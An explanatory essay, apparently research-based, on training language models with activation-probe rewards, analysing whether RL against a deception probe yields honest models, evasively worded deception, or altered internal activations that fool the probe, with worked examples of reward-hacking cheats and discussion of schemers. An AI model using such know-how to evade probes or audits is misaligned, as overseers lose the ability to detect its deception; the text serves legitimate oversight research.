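# Does reinforcement learning with an activation-probe reward change a model's internal representations?

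## What it means to reward a model through an activation probe

Developers train language models partly by reward, which means scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The score usually depends only on the text. A *probe reward* also uses the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the text. A small classifier, the probe, uses those numbers to estimate some property, such as how likely the text is to be deceptive. This training might make a model more honest, even in cases where no reader could spot the lie, or it might produce a model that deceives in ways the probe misses. Researchers disagree about whether such evasion would change the model's internals or only its wording, and the answer depends on details of the training method.

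### Activations and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. These lists are the model's *activations*. The *weights* are a much larger set of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. The weights change only during training, and the model uses them to compute new activations for each text.

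To build a probe, researchers collect labelled texts, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. For a linear probe the formula is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w is a list of fitted coefficients, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction, and the probe measures how far h extends along it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, built probes like this for Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. They had the model reply to toxic comments, averaged one layer's activations over all tokens in each reply, and fitted a logistic regression to 500 replies that a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

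Researchers are interested in using probes for reward because probes are cheap and because activations sometimes carry information that the model's text lacks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as graders while training a larger Gemma model to retract or correct its own false claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and they estimate that using a strong commercial model with web search would have cost about $344,000. When they used a probe to choose the best of 256 candidate corrections, the choice succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they used the model's own written ratings. The activations therefore contained a better ranking than the one the model gave when prompted.

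### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and a response sampled from it is a *rollout*. Sampling is random, so one prompt yields many different rollouts. A *policy-gradient* method scores them and adjusts the weights to make those with above-average reward more probable and the others less so. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* lecture slides describe this as a formal version of trial and error. It resembles imitation learning, except that the model imitates its own outputs in proportion to their reward and moves away from the bad ones. The slides also show that subtracting the average reward from each rollout's reward can make the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

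*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt instead. This saves the memory needed for one full set of model weights, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek later used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thought that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models.

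Suppose a model must write a function that sorts a list, and it earns a reward of 1 if the code passes one known test. The model can pass honestly by writing a function that sorts, or cheat by writing code that just returns the stored answer to that test. The model produces four rollouts, and a deception probe computes a score from the activations on each. The training program subtracts this score from the rollout's test reward.

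| Rollout | Test reward | Probe score | Net reward | Advantage with probe | Advantage without probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function, described honestly | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.10 | +0.58 |
| Failed attempt, described honestly | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.21 | −1.73 |
| Stored answer, passed off as a real function | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.75 | +0.58 |
| Stored answer, passed off in wording that the probe misses | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.87 | +0.58 |

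In GRPO, a rollout's *advantage* measures how its reward compares with the group's rewards. It is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is the rollout's net reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Without the probe, the working function and both cheats have the same advantage. With the probe, the plain cheat's reward falls below the group mean, so its advantage is negative and the update makes every token in that response less probable in its context. The reworded cheat's advantage is almost as high as the working function's.

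Any learned reward has errors, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on such a reward alone may come to exploit them. The usual remedy is to add another term to the update, a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. In the current formulation, as given in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), the reference is a fixed copy of the model from the start of training. For each token the penalty is q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. *DeepSeekMath* weighted this penalty by 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question.

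PPO commonly subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the training objective, which is why the penalty does not appear in the table. Either way, the penalty compares probabilities of text, so it would be zero for a model whose activations had changed but whose output probabilities had not.

### Differentiating through the probe

A training program can use the same probe another way, by adjusting each weight in the direction that would lower the probe's score on the current text. Calculus gives this direction because the score is a smooth function of the activations, which are a smooth function of the weights.

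Wehner and Fritz tried both methods. In one experiment, they sampled five replies to each prompt, used the probe only to pick the least and most toxic, and then trained the model to prefer the least toxic. In the other, they trained the model to reproduce toxic comments and added the probe's output to the loss, which training minimizes: L = L_LM + λ·p(h), where L_LM is the standard language-modelling loss, p(h) is the probe's estimate of toxicity and λ sets its weight. They kept the probe fixed and backpropagated through it into the model.

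The plain cheat from the table, which has a probe score of 0.9, illustrates the difference. If the gradient runs through the probe, the update pushes the model to compute the same words with activations that extend less far along w. This is *direct pressure* on the activations. Under GRPO, the program only subtracts the 0.9 from another number. The update makes the response less probable, but the score carries no information about which activations produced it or how to alter them. The probe reward therefore affects the activations only by changing which texts are likely, which is *indirect pressure*. It can be proved mathematically, under certain conditions, that the policy-gradient update contains no term for direct pressure.

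The reward can still change the activations indirectly. The same weights produce both the activations and the text, so a model that has learned to write differently may also represent concepts differently. This side effect is called *representation drift*, and it can also occur in training without a probe.

### Three possible results

If the penalty is strong enough to matter and the probe's average score falls during training, training could have produced any of three quite different models.

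The model may have become honest. In the example, it writes real sorting functions, or admits that it has failed to.

The model may instead have switched to *evasive text*. It still returns the stored answer and misrepresents what it has done, but in words that the probe gives a low score. The probe would have given this text a low score before training too, which a researcher can check by running the text through an unchanged copy of the original model.

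The last possibility is *altered activations*. The model writes the same plain cheat, word for word, but the probe now scores it 0.2 instead of 0.9 because the model processes those words differently. The same text would still score 0.9 if the probe read the original copy's activations.

Evasive text and altered activations both count as *undetected deception*, measured as the share of all responses that are deceptive and escape the detector. The dispute is over how likely altered activations are when no gradient passes through the probe, and whether training reaches honest text more easily than either form of undetected deception.

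Which model the probe reads also matters. A *live probe* reads the policy's own activations as the policy changes. Prasad and colleagues instead used a *frozen-copy probe*, which reads the activations of the unchanged starting model when it is given the policy's text. The reward then depends only on the text, so changing the policy's activations without changing its text has no effect on the reward. The policy can still produce text that evades the probe, because a probe on the frozen copy misses the same things throughout training.

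Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that has been sampled, and much of the case for optimism rests on this. The Stanford slides give the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for forward speed. If one sampled attempt falls forwards and none of the others makes real headway, the update encourages falling forwards, even if walking would earn far more reward. Evasive deception, like walking, can't be reinforced until it is sampled. The reworded cheat gained its advantage of +0.87 only because it happened to be among the four samples.

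A small GRPO experiment on arithmetic, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, is consistent with this. The cheats that emerged were obvious. The model almost never sampled the subtle ones, where a probe would have been most useful, so training had little to reinforce. A model trained on a task with more ways to cheat than simple arithmetic might well sample some subtle ones.

The evasive response can also develop gradually. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, describes how a deceptive plan that avoids detection by chance would become more frequent once rewarded, and how a plan that only partly avoids detection could earn slightly more reward and lead to one that avoids it fully. He is describing a brain-like system in which reward cannot directly change the part that the detector reads, and he considers the danger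 greater for ordinary language models.

### When the detector becomes the target

The probe's score falls in all three results, so it cannot be used to tell which one has occurred. This is the main practical worry about probe rewards. A low score was evidence of an honest response before training, but afterwards it may be evidence only that the model has become good at producing low scores. In that case, anyone who relied on the same probe to audit the finished model would not notice that the audit no longer worked.

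Some writers conclude that detectors of this kind should not be used in training. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of misaligned thoughts favours partly better thoughts and partly misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. His rule is to train only on the final output and to use every method of inspecting the model's internals only to detect misbehaviour. Byrnes accepts the argument as it applies to straightforward training of language models. He would make an exception if interpretability tools became thorough enough to catch every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely.

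The opposing view is that all alignment training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, whether based on text or activations. A developer may therefore train against some detectors if others stay out of the reward and do not fail whenever the first ones do. Researchers can fit probes to different data or at different layers and hold some back, or fit new ones after training. Defenders of this view can point out that training on lie detectors has produced honesty in some set-ups and evasion in others, as Wehner and Fritz note of earlier work, so a blanket ban would also rule out the set-ups that produce honesty.

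Wehner and Fritz tested held-out probes in their toxicity experiments, measuring success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). After preference training that used a single probe to judge replies, held-out probes had an AUC of 0.94 and freshly fitted probes 0.93. When training used the text classifier instead, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.77. This is mildly encouraging, but the results come from one run per condition, and toxicity is usually plain from the text, unlike a well-made lie. The model also trained on replies sampled once, before training began, so it had less opportunity to find new ways around the probe than it would under GRPO.

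It is also hard to know how independent a held-out probe is. Wehner and Fritz's probes pointed in clearly different directions, which suggests that they would not all fail together. But they were all trained on labels from the same text classifier, so they could all miss the kinds of toxic reply that the classifier tends to miss.

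## What the policy-gradient update contains and what it leaves out

Part of the dispute over altered activations is mathematical. If the training program treats the probe's score as a constant when computing the gradient, no term in the policy-gradient update pushes a model to produce the same text with lower-scoring activations. Activations can still change for other reasons, and the argument does not cover some training methods.

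### The gradient of expected reward

Let θ stand for the model's weights, y for a response, and π(y) for the probability that a model with those weights produces y. If a live probe supplies part of the reward, then

r(y, θ) = R(y) − λ·p(h(y, θ)),

where R(y) is the reward for the text itself, such as a test result, h(y, θ) is the activation vector that the model computes on y, p is the probe's score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. R depends only on the text. The probe's score also depends on the weights, because a model with different weights computes different activations on the same words.

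Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which is the average of r(y, θ) over all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities:

J = Σ π(y)·r(y, θ).

The gradient ∇J lists how fast J rises as each weight rises. Both factors inside the sum depend on θ, so the product rule of calculus gives

∇J = Σ ∇π(y)·r(y, θ) + Σ π(y)·∇r(y, θ).

A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so the program needs quantities that it can average over a sample. The sum on the right is already an average of this kind. The sum on the left becomes one too, because ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y). The result is

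∇J = E[r(y, θ)·∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y, θ)],

where E means the average over sampled responses. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give this formula for any problem in which the same parameters control both a probability distribution and the quantity to average over it.

Call E[r(y, θ)·∇log π(y)] the *likelihood term*. For each sampled response, it takes the change in the weights that would make that response more probable and multiplies it by the reward. Call E[∇r(y, θ)] the *direct term*. It holds the text fixed and measures how the reward for that text changes with the weights. R(y) drops out of it, because the task reward doesn't change unless the text does. For a linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), what remains is

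∇r = −λ·p(1 − p)·∇(w·h).

A step in this direction reduces the activations' component along w on the same words, which is what direct pressure means. Policy-gradient training uses only the likelihood term, not the direct term.

### Why the direct term is missing

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. It changes each weight by α(r − b)e, where α is a step size, r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and e is the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to that weight. The reward enters only as a number. Williams proved that if α is the same for every weight, the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. His proof assumes that the weights affect the reward only through the output. This holds for a unit test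 or a human rater, but not for a live probe, because the probe reads activations that can change with the weights even when the output is fixed.

His guarantee therefore fails for a live probe. If g is the likelihood term and d is the direct term, a small step along g changes the expected reward in proportion to g·g + g·d. When d opposes g strongly enough, this sum is negative and the update lowers the expected reward. That could happen if the weight changes that made honest answers more common also raised the probe's scores on every answer.

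GRPO has the same structure with some additions. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) gives its objective. For each token, the program multiplies the rollout's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. It clips this ratio to limit how far one batch can shift the text the model generates, and subtracts the KL penalty. The ratio and the KL penalty depend on the weights only through token probabilities, and the program treats the advantage as a constant when it differentiates. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues) makes this argument about probe penalties and proves that standard policy-gradient updates contain no gradient term that passes through the probe.

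A programmer could restore the direct term by differentiating a single surrogate objective, which Schulman and colleagues show gives an estimate of the full gradient. This objective is the log-probabilities multiplied by the sampled rewards, held constant, plus the rewards themselves, left differentiable. Policy-gradient programs usually omit the second part because they cannot differentiate the reward. The likelihood term needs only the reward's value, so it works for rewards that jump between 0 and 1 and for discrete outputs such as tokens.

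A probe is differentiable, however, even when the rest of the reward isn't. A developer could run GRPO on the test results and add the probe's score to the loss as a separate penalty. People might still call this reinforcement learning with a probe, but the penalty would put direct pressure on the activations, which might even adapt to the probe before the text did. The penalty gives a direction for every weight from a single response, whereas the likelihood term uses only one number per rollout, and Schulman and colleagues note that likelihood-based estimates tend to be noisier.

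### Live and frozen-copy probes

Schulman and colleagues work out which terms a gradient contains by graphing which quantities influence which. If every path from the weights to the reward runs through a random draw, the gradient has only a likelihood term. Any path without a random draw adds a direct term.

With a frozen-copy probe, the policy's weights affect the reward only through the sampled text. The copy's weights never change, so ∇r is zero and the likelihood term is the whole gradient. With a live probe, the policy's weights also affect the reward through the activations, even when the sampled text is held fixed.

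Changing a model's activations can by itself raise its reward under a live probe, but not under a frozen-copy probe. If two models write identical text, the one with lower live-probe scores has the higher expected reward. But the policy-gradient update contains no information about how to turn one model into the other.

Prasad and colleagues used the frozen copy only for the training reward. After training, they ran the same probes on the trained policy's own activations to choose the best of several samples. They expected this to work because the policy had started from the same weights as the frozen copy. Wehner and Fritz's preference training also resembled a frozen-copy design, because the probe ranked replies that the model had produced before training began.

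Running the probe on a frozen copy need not add much compute. The KL penalty already requires running a reference model over every response, and if the reference is the starting model, the same pass produces the activations that the probe needs. But the probe's score then depends only on how the starting model represents the text. If the policy learns a new fact during training and lies about it, the starting model may not represent the statement as false.

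### An example with two weights

Suppose a model answers a prompt either deceptively or honestly, each with probability 0.5. The deceptive answer earns 2 and the honest answer earns 1, each minus three times its score from a live probe. The probe scores the deceptive answer 0.8 and the honest answer 0.1, so the net rewards are 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 for deception and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for honesty.

Suppose also that the model has only two weights, a and c. The weight a is the log-odds of the deceptive answer, so raising it makes deception more common. The weight c shifts the probe's linear output, w·h + b, on the deceptive answer but doesn't affect what the model writes.

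The expected reward changes with a at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.4 − 0.7) = −0.275. Training therefore lowers a. With a step size of 1, the average update reduces the probability of deception from 50% to about 43%. Individual updates vary, and Williams notes that one simple two-choice version of REINFORCE always has some chance of settling on the worse choice, even though it moves towards the better one on average.

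Lowering c would also raise the expected reward. The deceptive score changes with c at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because the deceptive answer appears half the time and the penalty multiplies the score by 3, the expected reward changes with c at a rate of −0.5 × 3 × 0.16 = −0.24, nearly as fast as it changes with a. Following the full gradient would therefore make the model both less deceptive and harder to catch. But the policy-gradient update to c is exactly zero, because c has no effect on log π(y).

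Sampling more rollouts would not show whether the same text would have scored lower under a different c. Every rollout in a batch comes from a model with the same c, so two rollouts' scores differ only because their texts differ.

### Why activations change anyway

A real model has few weights, if any, that behave like c, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations.

This is easiest to see at the last layer. The model multiplies that layer's activation vector h by a matrix containing one output vector for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to h is that token's output vector minus the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. The update therefore pushes h towards the sampled token's output vector when the advantage is positive and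 away from it when the advantage is negative. Direct pressure would push h along −w whatever the token, but w doesn't appear in this gradient, and the probe affects only the size and sign of the push.

The token vectors may still overlap with the probe's direction w, in which case a change in wording shifts h up or down along w. The gradient also passes back into the earlier layers, which may include the layer the probe reads. Williams covered the case where only the output units are random and ordinary backpropagation trains the deterministic units behind them.

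The same thing happens across tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues try to explain why GRPO works so well without a critic, the second network that PPO uses to predict reward. They argue that attention lets a language model use its activations on earlier tokens to process later ones, so the gradient at one token contains that token's own contribution plus contributions from all the later tokens that depend on it. They write the equation for the last layer, but attention in a standard model takes its input from the layers below the last, so the effect must occur in those lower layers.

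In the sorting task, for instance, a cheating model reads the known test and later writes out the stored answer. If the cheat earns a positive advantage, the update changes the activations on the test tokens to make the stored answer more likely several lines later. This may change the score of a probe that reads those activations, even though the update changed them only for their effect on the text.

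Asadulaev and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with continuous outputs and added noise, the GRPO update equals, on average, an expression containing the slope of the reward with respect to the output. This slope describes how the reward changes when the model produces something different. Direct pressure concerns how the reward changes when the output stays the same, so the result does not show that the update includes direct pressure.

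Their experiments used a reward that did depend directly on the weights. They took 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, from different stages of its initial training and had each one copy a label from the prompt. The reward was the probability the model assigned to the correct label. On the same samples, they calculated the reward's true gradient with respect to the activations and the gradient that reinforcement learning supplies when it treats the reward as a constant. They combined the mismatch between the two gradients with a measure of each checkpoint's room for improvement into a single score. This score predicted the gains from GRPO fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.60.

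The reinforcement-learning gradient could therefore be useful in that task even though it left out the gradient of the reward itself. But the task favored this result, because when the model samples the correct label, both gradients increase the log-probability of the same token and so agree in direction. A probe's score on a fixed text has no such link to any token's probability, so the two gradients could be unrelated. The experimenters describe the set-up as "partially toy-like".

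### When drift makes deception pay

GRPO samples a batch of rollouts, scores them, and may then make several updates from them. The probability ratio adjusts for text that has become more or less likely since sampling. Nothing adjusts the probe's scores, which still come from the older weights. In the next batch, a live probe reads the new activations, so any drift from the earlier updates now affects the reward.

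In the two-answer example, the deceptive answer gets a higher reward than the honest one when 2 − 3s > 0.7, where s is the deceptive answer's score, which means s must be below about 0.433. Suppose drift changes the scores while the model still gives each answer half the time.

| Situation | Deceptive score | Honest score | Net reward for deception | Net reward for honesty | GRPO advantage of deception |
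|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Deceptive score drifts to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Deceptive score drifts to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +1 |
| Both scores fall by 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −1 |

When the deceptive score falls to 0.4, selection among the texts starts to reward deception, and the update makes it more common. This happens even though no earlier update was designed to lower that score. The resulting model has altered activations.

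GRPO makes the switch abrupt. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. In an evenly split group, deceptive rollouts have an advantage of −1 at a score of 0.44 and +1 at a score of 0.43. In practice, scores would vary among deceptive rollouts, which would make the switch more gradual.

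Drift that comes late, when deception is already rare, has less effect at first. Under a plain policy gradient, the update to a is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of deception. If training has already reduced deception to 1% of answers, the same reward gap moves a about 25 times more slowly than it does at 50%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this slowdown to a factor of about five for large groups. With either method, the drift has no effect until the model samples a deceptive answer.

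Selection also does not maintain the drift. If later updates happen to push the score back above 0.433, deception no longer increases reward, and no term in the update counteracts the change. Under direct pressure, the program would correct the activations whenever the score rose.

The drift could sustain itself if the weight changes that make deception more common also lower its probe score. For example, a model that comes to treat stored answers as a normal way to solve a task might write them more often and process them less like deception. Each round of reinforcement would then lower the score further. The policy-gradient formula does not rule this out, and only measurements of drift in trained models can show how common it is.

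### Drift that affects every answer

The outcome differs in the table's last row, where drift lowers every score in a group by the same amount δ and so raises every reward by λδ. The group's mean reward also rises by λδ and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are unchanged. The full gradient would favor this drift because it raises the expected reward, but GRPO does not.

In REINFORCE, too, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, even without group normalization. Like subtracting a baseline, it has no effect on average because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so for any constant k, E[k·∇log π(y)] = k·∇Σπ(y) = 0. In GRPO, the drift only has to be equal among responses to the same prompt to cancel, since GRPO never compares rewards across prompts.

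A developer who plotted the average probe score during training would still see it fall, although the reward had not selected for the change. The probe would rank deceptive answers above honest ones just as well as before, but a detector with a fixed threshold might now miss some deceptive answers.

This result depends on both scores changing by the same amount, but equal changes in the activations don't change the scores equally. The function σ flattens as its output approaches 0, so an honest answer's already low score can't fall much further. Suppose that drift lowers the probe's linear output by 2.1 on both answers in the example. The deceptive score falls from 0.8 to 0.33 and the honest score from 0.1 to 0.01. The net reward is then higher for deception (1.01) than for honesty (0.96). A penalty on the linear output itself would avoid this problem, because an equal shift would change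 both penalties by the same amount.

### Training methods outside the argument

In PPO, the probe reward can also change the policy's activations through the critic, if the developer saves memory by building the critic on top of the policy's own layers. The critic learns to predict the reward, which includes the probe penalty, and the gradient from its prediction error updates the shared layers. This gradient doesn't depend on making any text more or less likely. It favors activations from which the critic can predict the penalty, which is different from lowering the penalty and might even make deception easier to detect. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this issue.

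The argument also assumes that only the choice of tokens is random. Williams describes networks with random units in the hidden layers, where REINFORCE treats each unit's value as a choice to reward or discourage. If one of these units draws its value from a bell curve, the update moves the center of the curve towards values that earned more than the baseline. If a live probe reads this unit, two rollouts could contain the same words but have different activations, and the update would favor the activations that the probe scores lower. This could apply to a model that reasons in sampled vectors instead of sampled words, if the program rewards the choice of vector.

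*Evolution strategies* make many copies of a model, add a small random change to each copy's weights, measure the reward each copy earns, and move the original model's weights towards those of the copies that earned the most. This doesn't require differentiating the probe or the model. Schulman and colleagues' formula for the likelihood term still applies, but the random draw is a set of weights instead of a text.

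In the two-answer example, a copy with c lowered by 0.5 scores the deceptive answer at 0.71 and has an expected reward of about 0.29. A copy with c raised by 0.5 scores it at 0.87 and has an expected reward of about 0.05. The two copies write the deceptive answer equally often, but the program still moves c down, at almost exactly the rate of 0.24 that the direct term gives. When the random changes are small, the average update follows the full gradient, including the direct pressure that a policy gradient omits.

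Whether the program can select for altered activations depends on where the random variation enters, not just on whether a gradient passes through the probe. A program that compares texts from a single set of weights can select only among texts, but one that compares different sets of weights can select for altered activations using only the final score.

Developers can introduce this second kind of comparison without changing their training algorithm. Suppose a team trains ten models with GRPO from different random seeds and keeps the one with the highest reward from a live probe. No run puts direct pressure on the activations, but they will have drifted differently in each one. Choosing by reward favors any run in which deceptive text happens to score low on the probe. The same applies to choosing among checkpoints from one run. A frozen-copy probe would prevent this, because its score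 depends only on the text.

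## Arguments about whether honesty is easier to learn than undetected deception

Even if a probe reward changes activations only by changing the text a model writes, the model can lower the probe's score by writing either honestly or evasively. Optimists expect honesty because they think it is easier to learn, while pessimists think undetected deception is easier. The two sides often mean different things by "easier", and these kinds of ease don't all affect policy-gradient training equally.

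### Four meanings of "easier"

One behavior can have a *shorter description* than another. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers two measures of this: the length of a program that does what the network does, and the number of parameters (weights) the network uses to do it. He mostly uses the second, because it doesn't depend on the choice of programming language and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. A behavior can also take *less computation*, such as fewer reasoning steps before the answer. It can be *closer to the starting model*, meaning that the model's output probabilities have to change less to produce it. It can also be *more frequent in the samples* the model generates during training.

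When two responses receive the same above-average reward, policy-gradient training reinforces the more frequent one more strongly. In a very simple model with one adjustable weight for each possible response, raising a weight makes that response more probable. The average update to a response's weight is π·(r − J), where π is the response's probability, r is its reward and J is the average reward. If 30% of samples are working functions, 1% are cheats that the probe misses, and both receive a reward of 1 while everything else receives 0, then J is 0.31. The weight for the working function rises by 0.30 × 0.69, or about 0.21, which is 30 times the increase of about 0.007 for the undetected cheat.

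Closeness to the starting policy matters because each update begins from the current policy, so a short run can reach only nearby policies. A KL penalty also explicitly discourages moving away.

The policy-gradient update has no term for description length or computation. A standard language model has the same number of weights, and does roughly the same computation per token, whether or not it is lying. Carlsmith describes two ways these properties could still matter. A simple algorithm might leave more parameters free for other uses and so get more reward. Training might also have an *inductive bias* towards simple solutions, favoring them over others that get equal reward. The first effect reaches the update through the reward, because a lie that needs a long chain of reasoning will fail more often. The second comes from the network, where responses share weights. Reinforcing one response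 therefore also changes the probabilities of others, and a bias towards simplicity could influence which ones.

### The case for honesty

Some interpretability researchers argue that a probe can be useful in training even if it can be evaded. If evading the probe were the only way to earn a high reward, training would reinforce every evasion the model sampled, and the probe would have to withstand all of them. When the model can earn the same reward honestly, evasion only has to be harder to learn than honesty. This much weaker condition might hold in the sorting task, because the model already writes some working functions.

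The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that evasion is harder, and the usual reason is that a deceiver has more to do. It must represent the truth, construct a false account that fits the known facts, and avoid whatever the detector catches. An honest model only has to do the first of these. Carlsmith makes a similar point about *schemers*, his term for AI systems that perform well in training to gain power later. A schemer has to work out how good performance serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to act on that goal. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal, and he suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

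The cheat in the sorting task avoids most of this extra effort. Returning a stored answer takes less work than writing a sorting function, and the model doesn't need a long-term plan or a representation of the detector. If a certain wording happens to score low, repeated updates can turn it into a habit even if the model contains no information about why it works. A lie that has to stay consistent over a long conversation would take more extra effort than a single false sentence about a function.

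Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, also argue that "telling the truth is easier than making an elaborate lie", basing this on expected reward. At OpenAI they train models to follow an answer with a *confession*, a second output that a judge scores only for honesty. Admitting to a cheat doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. They imagine a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating maximizes the expected reward for the answer, but the model can still show how it cheated in the confession. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. They expect judges to accept honest confessions more often than false denials in many cases, because checking one admitted fault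 is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

Deception can be easier to learn than honesty when the misconduct is subtle. Suppose a judge would notice concealed tampering in only 0.1% of cases, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of the tampering and mark it as inaccurate in 5%. A model that confessed to a few trivial faults and omitted the tampering would then earn more reward than one that disclosed it.

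A probe penalty on the answer itself also lacks the separation that makes confessions attractive. Take the same programming problem, and suppose that the probe flags cheats with probability d and honest answers with probability f, and that each flag costs λ. An honest attempt earns 0.1 − λf on average and a cheat earns 0.5 − λd, so honesty pays better only if

λ(d − f) > 0.4.

If the probe flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest answers, any λ above about 0.47 is enough. If the model finds a wording that the probe flags only 10% of the time, λ has to exceed 8. If the probe flags that wording no more often than it flags honest answers, no penalty is large enough. The argument therefore fails if a fixed detector has even one such gap and the model samples text that falls into it.

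A developer could retrain the probe during the run to close gaps as they appear. This makes evasion harder to learn, which supports the view that honesty is easier to learn than undetected deception. But some researchers who defend probe rewards are wary of retraining, because a model that keeps beating new probes may end up with representations that no simple probe can read.

### Staying close to the starting model

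Another argument that honesty is easier to learn starts from how reinforcement learning collects its data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the reinforcement learning method GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from an outside source. Both methods were used to train Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. GRPO used only a pass-or-fail reward, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model and had lost much less of their ability on other tasks.

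To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One reinforced correct answers from the model's own samples without penalizing wrong ones. The other used both correct and incorrect answers from outside the model. The first method kept the model close to its starting point, as GRPO did, while the second behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore came from learning from the model's own samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents this as a complement to its own account, which also attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples.

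Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among all policies that always earn full reward. The reward must be 0 or 1, the set of possible responses must be finite, and the available policies must form a convex family. The policies a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex family. The proof treats training as alternating between two steps. The first discards the unrewarded samples and keeps the rest in their existing proportions, which is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes every sample a success. The second finds the available policy that best fits the resulting distribution.

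The theorem is less reassuring about probe rewards than its name suggests. In the example above, the closest successful policy produces no plain cheats but keeps working functions and undetected cheats in their original ratio of 30 to 1. Working functions therefore rise from 30% of responses to about 97%, and undetected cheats rise from 1% to about 3%.

Closeness to the starting model counts heavily against a model that always deceives. The KL divergence from the starting model is −log(0.01), or about 4.6, for a policy that produces only the undetected cheats, and −log(0.30), or about 1.20, for one that produces only the working functions. But the mixture of the two has a divergence of −log(0.31), or about 1.17, so it is slightly closer than complete honesty. Staying close to an honest model therefore makes widespread deception unlikely, but it doesn't favor removing the small amount that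 remains.

The simple model with one weight per response does better, because the ordinary gradient widens the lead of whichever rewarded response is more common. A real network probably falls between the two, since its responses share weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't reach the closest solution exactly. In a small digit-classification task, they calculated that solution and trained a network to imitate it, and this network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

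These arguments depend on the starting model being mostly honest when it succeeds. A model already trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with weak tests may cheat more often than it solves them. If undetected cheats made up 10% of its samples and working functions 5%, the successful policy closest to that model would deceive two-thirds of the time. Developers who want to benefit from the policy staying close to the starting model should therefore introduce the probe before the model learns to cheat, or start from a checkpoint from before it did.

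KL divergence also measures only changes in text, so a model's closeness to the original is relevant to whether it writes evasively, not to whether its activations have changed. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task, networks that had forgotten the same amount, and so had about the same KL divergence from the original, could differ in how much their activations had shifted, depending on the training method.

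### Telling the truth or predicting the judge

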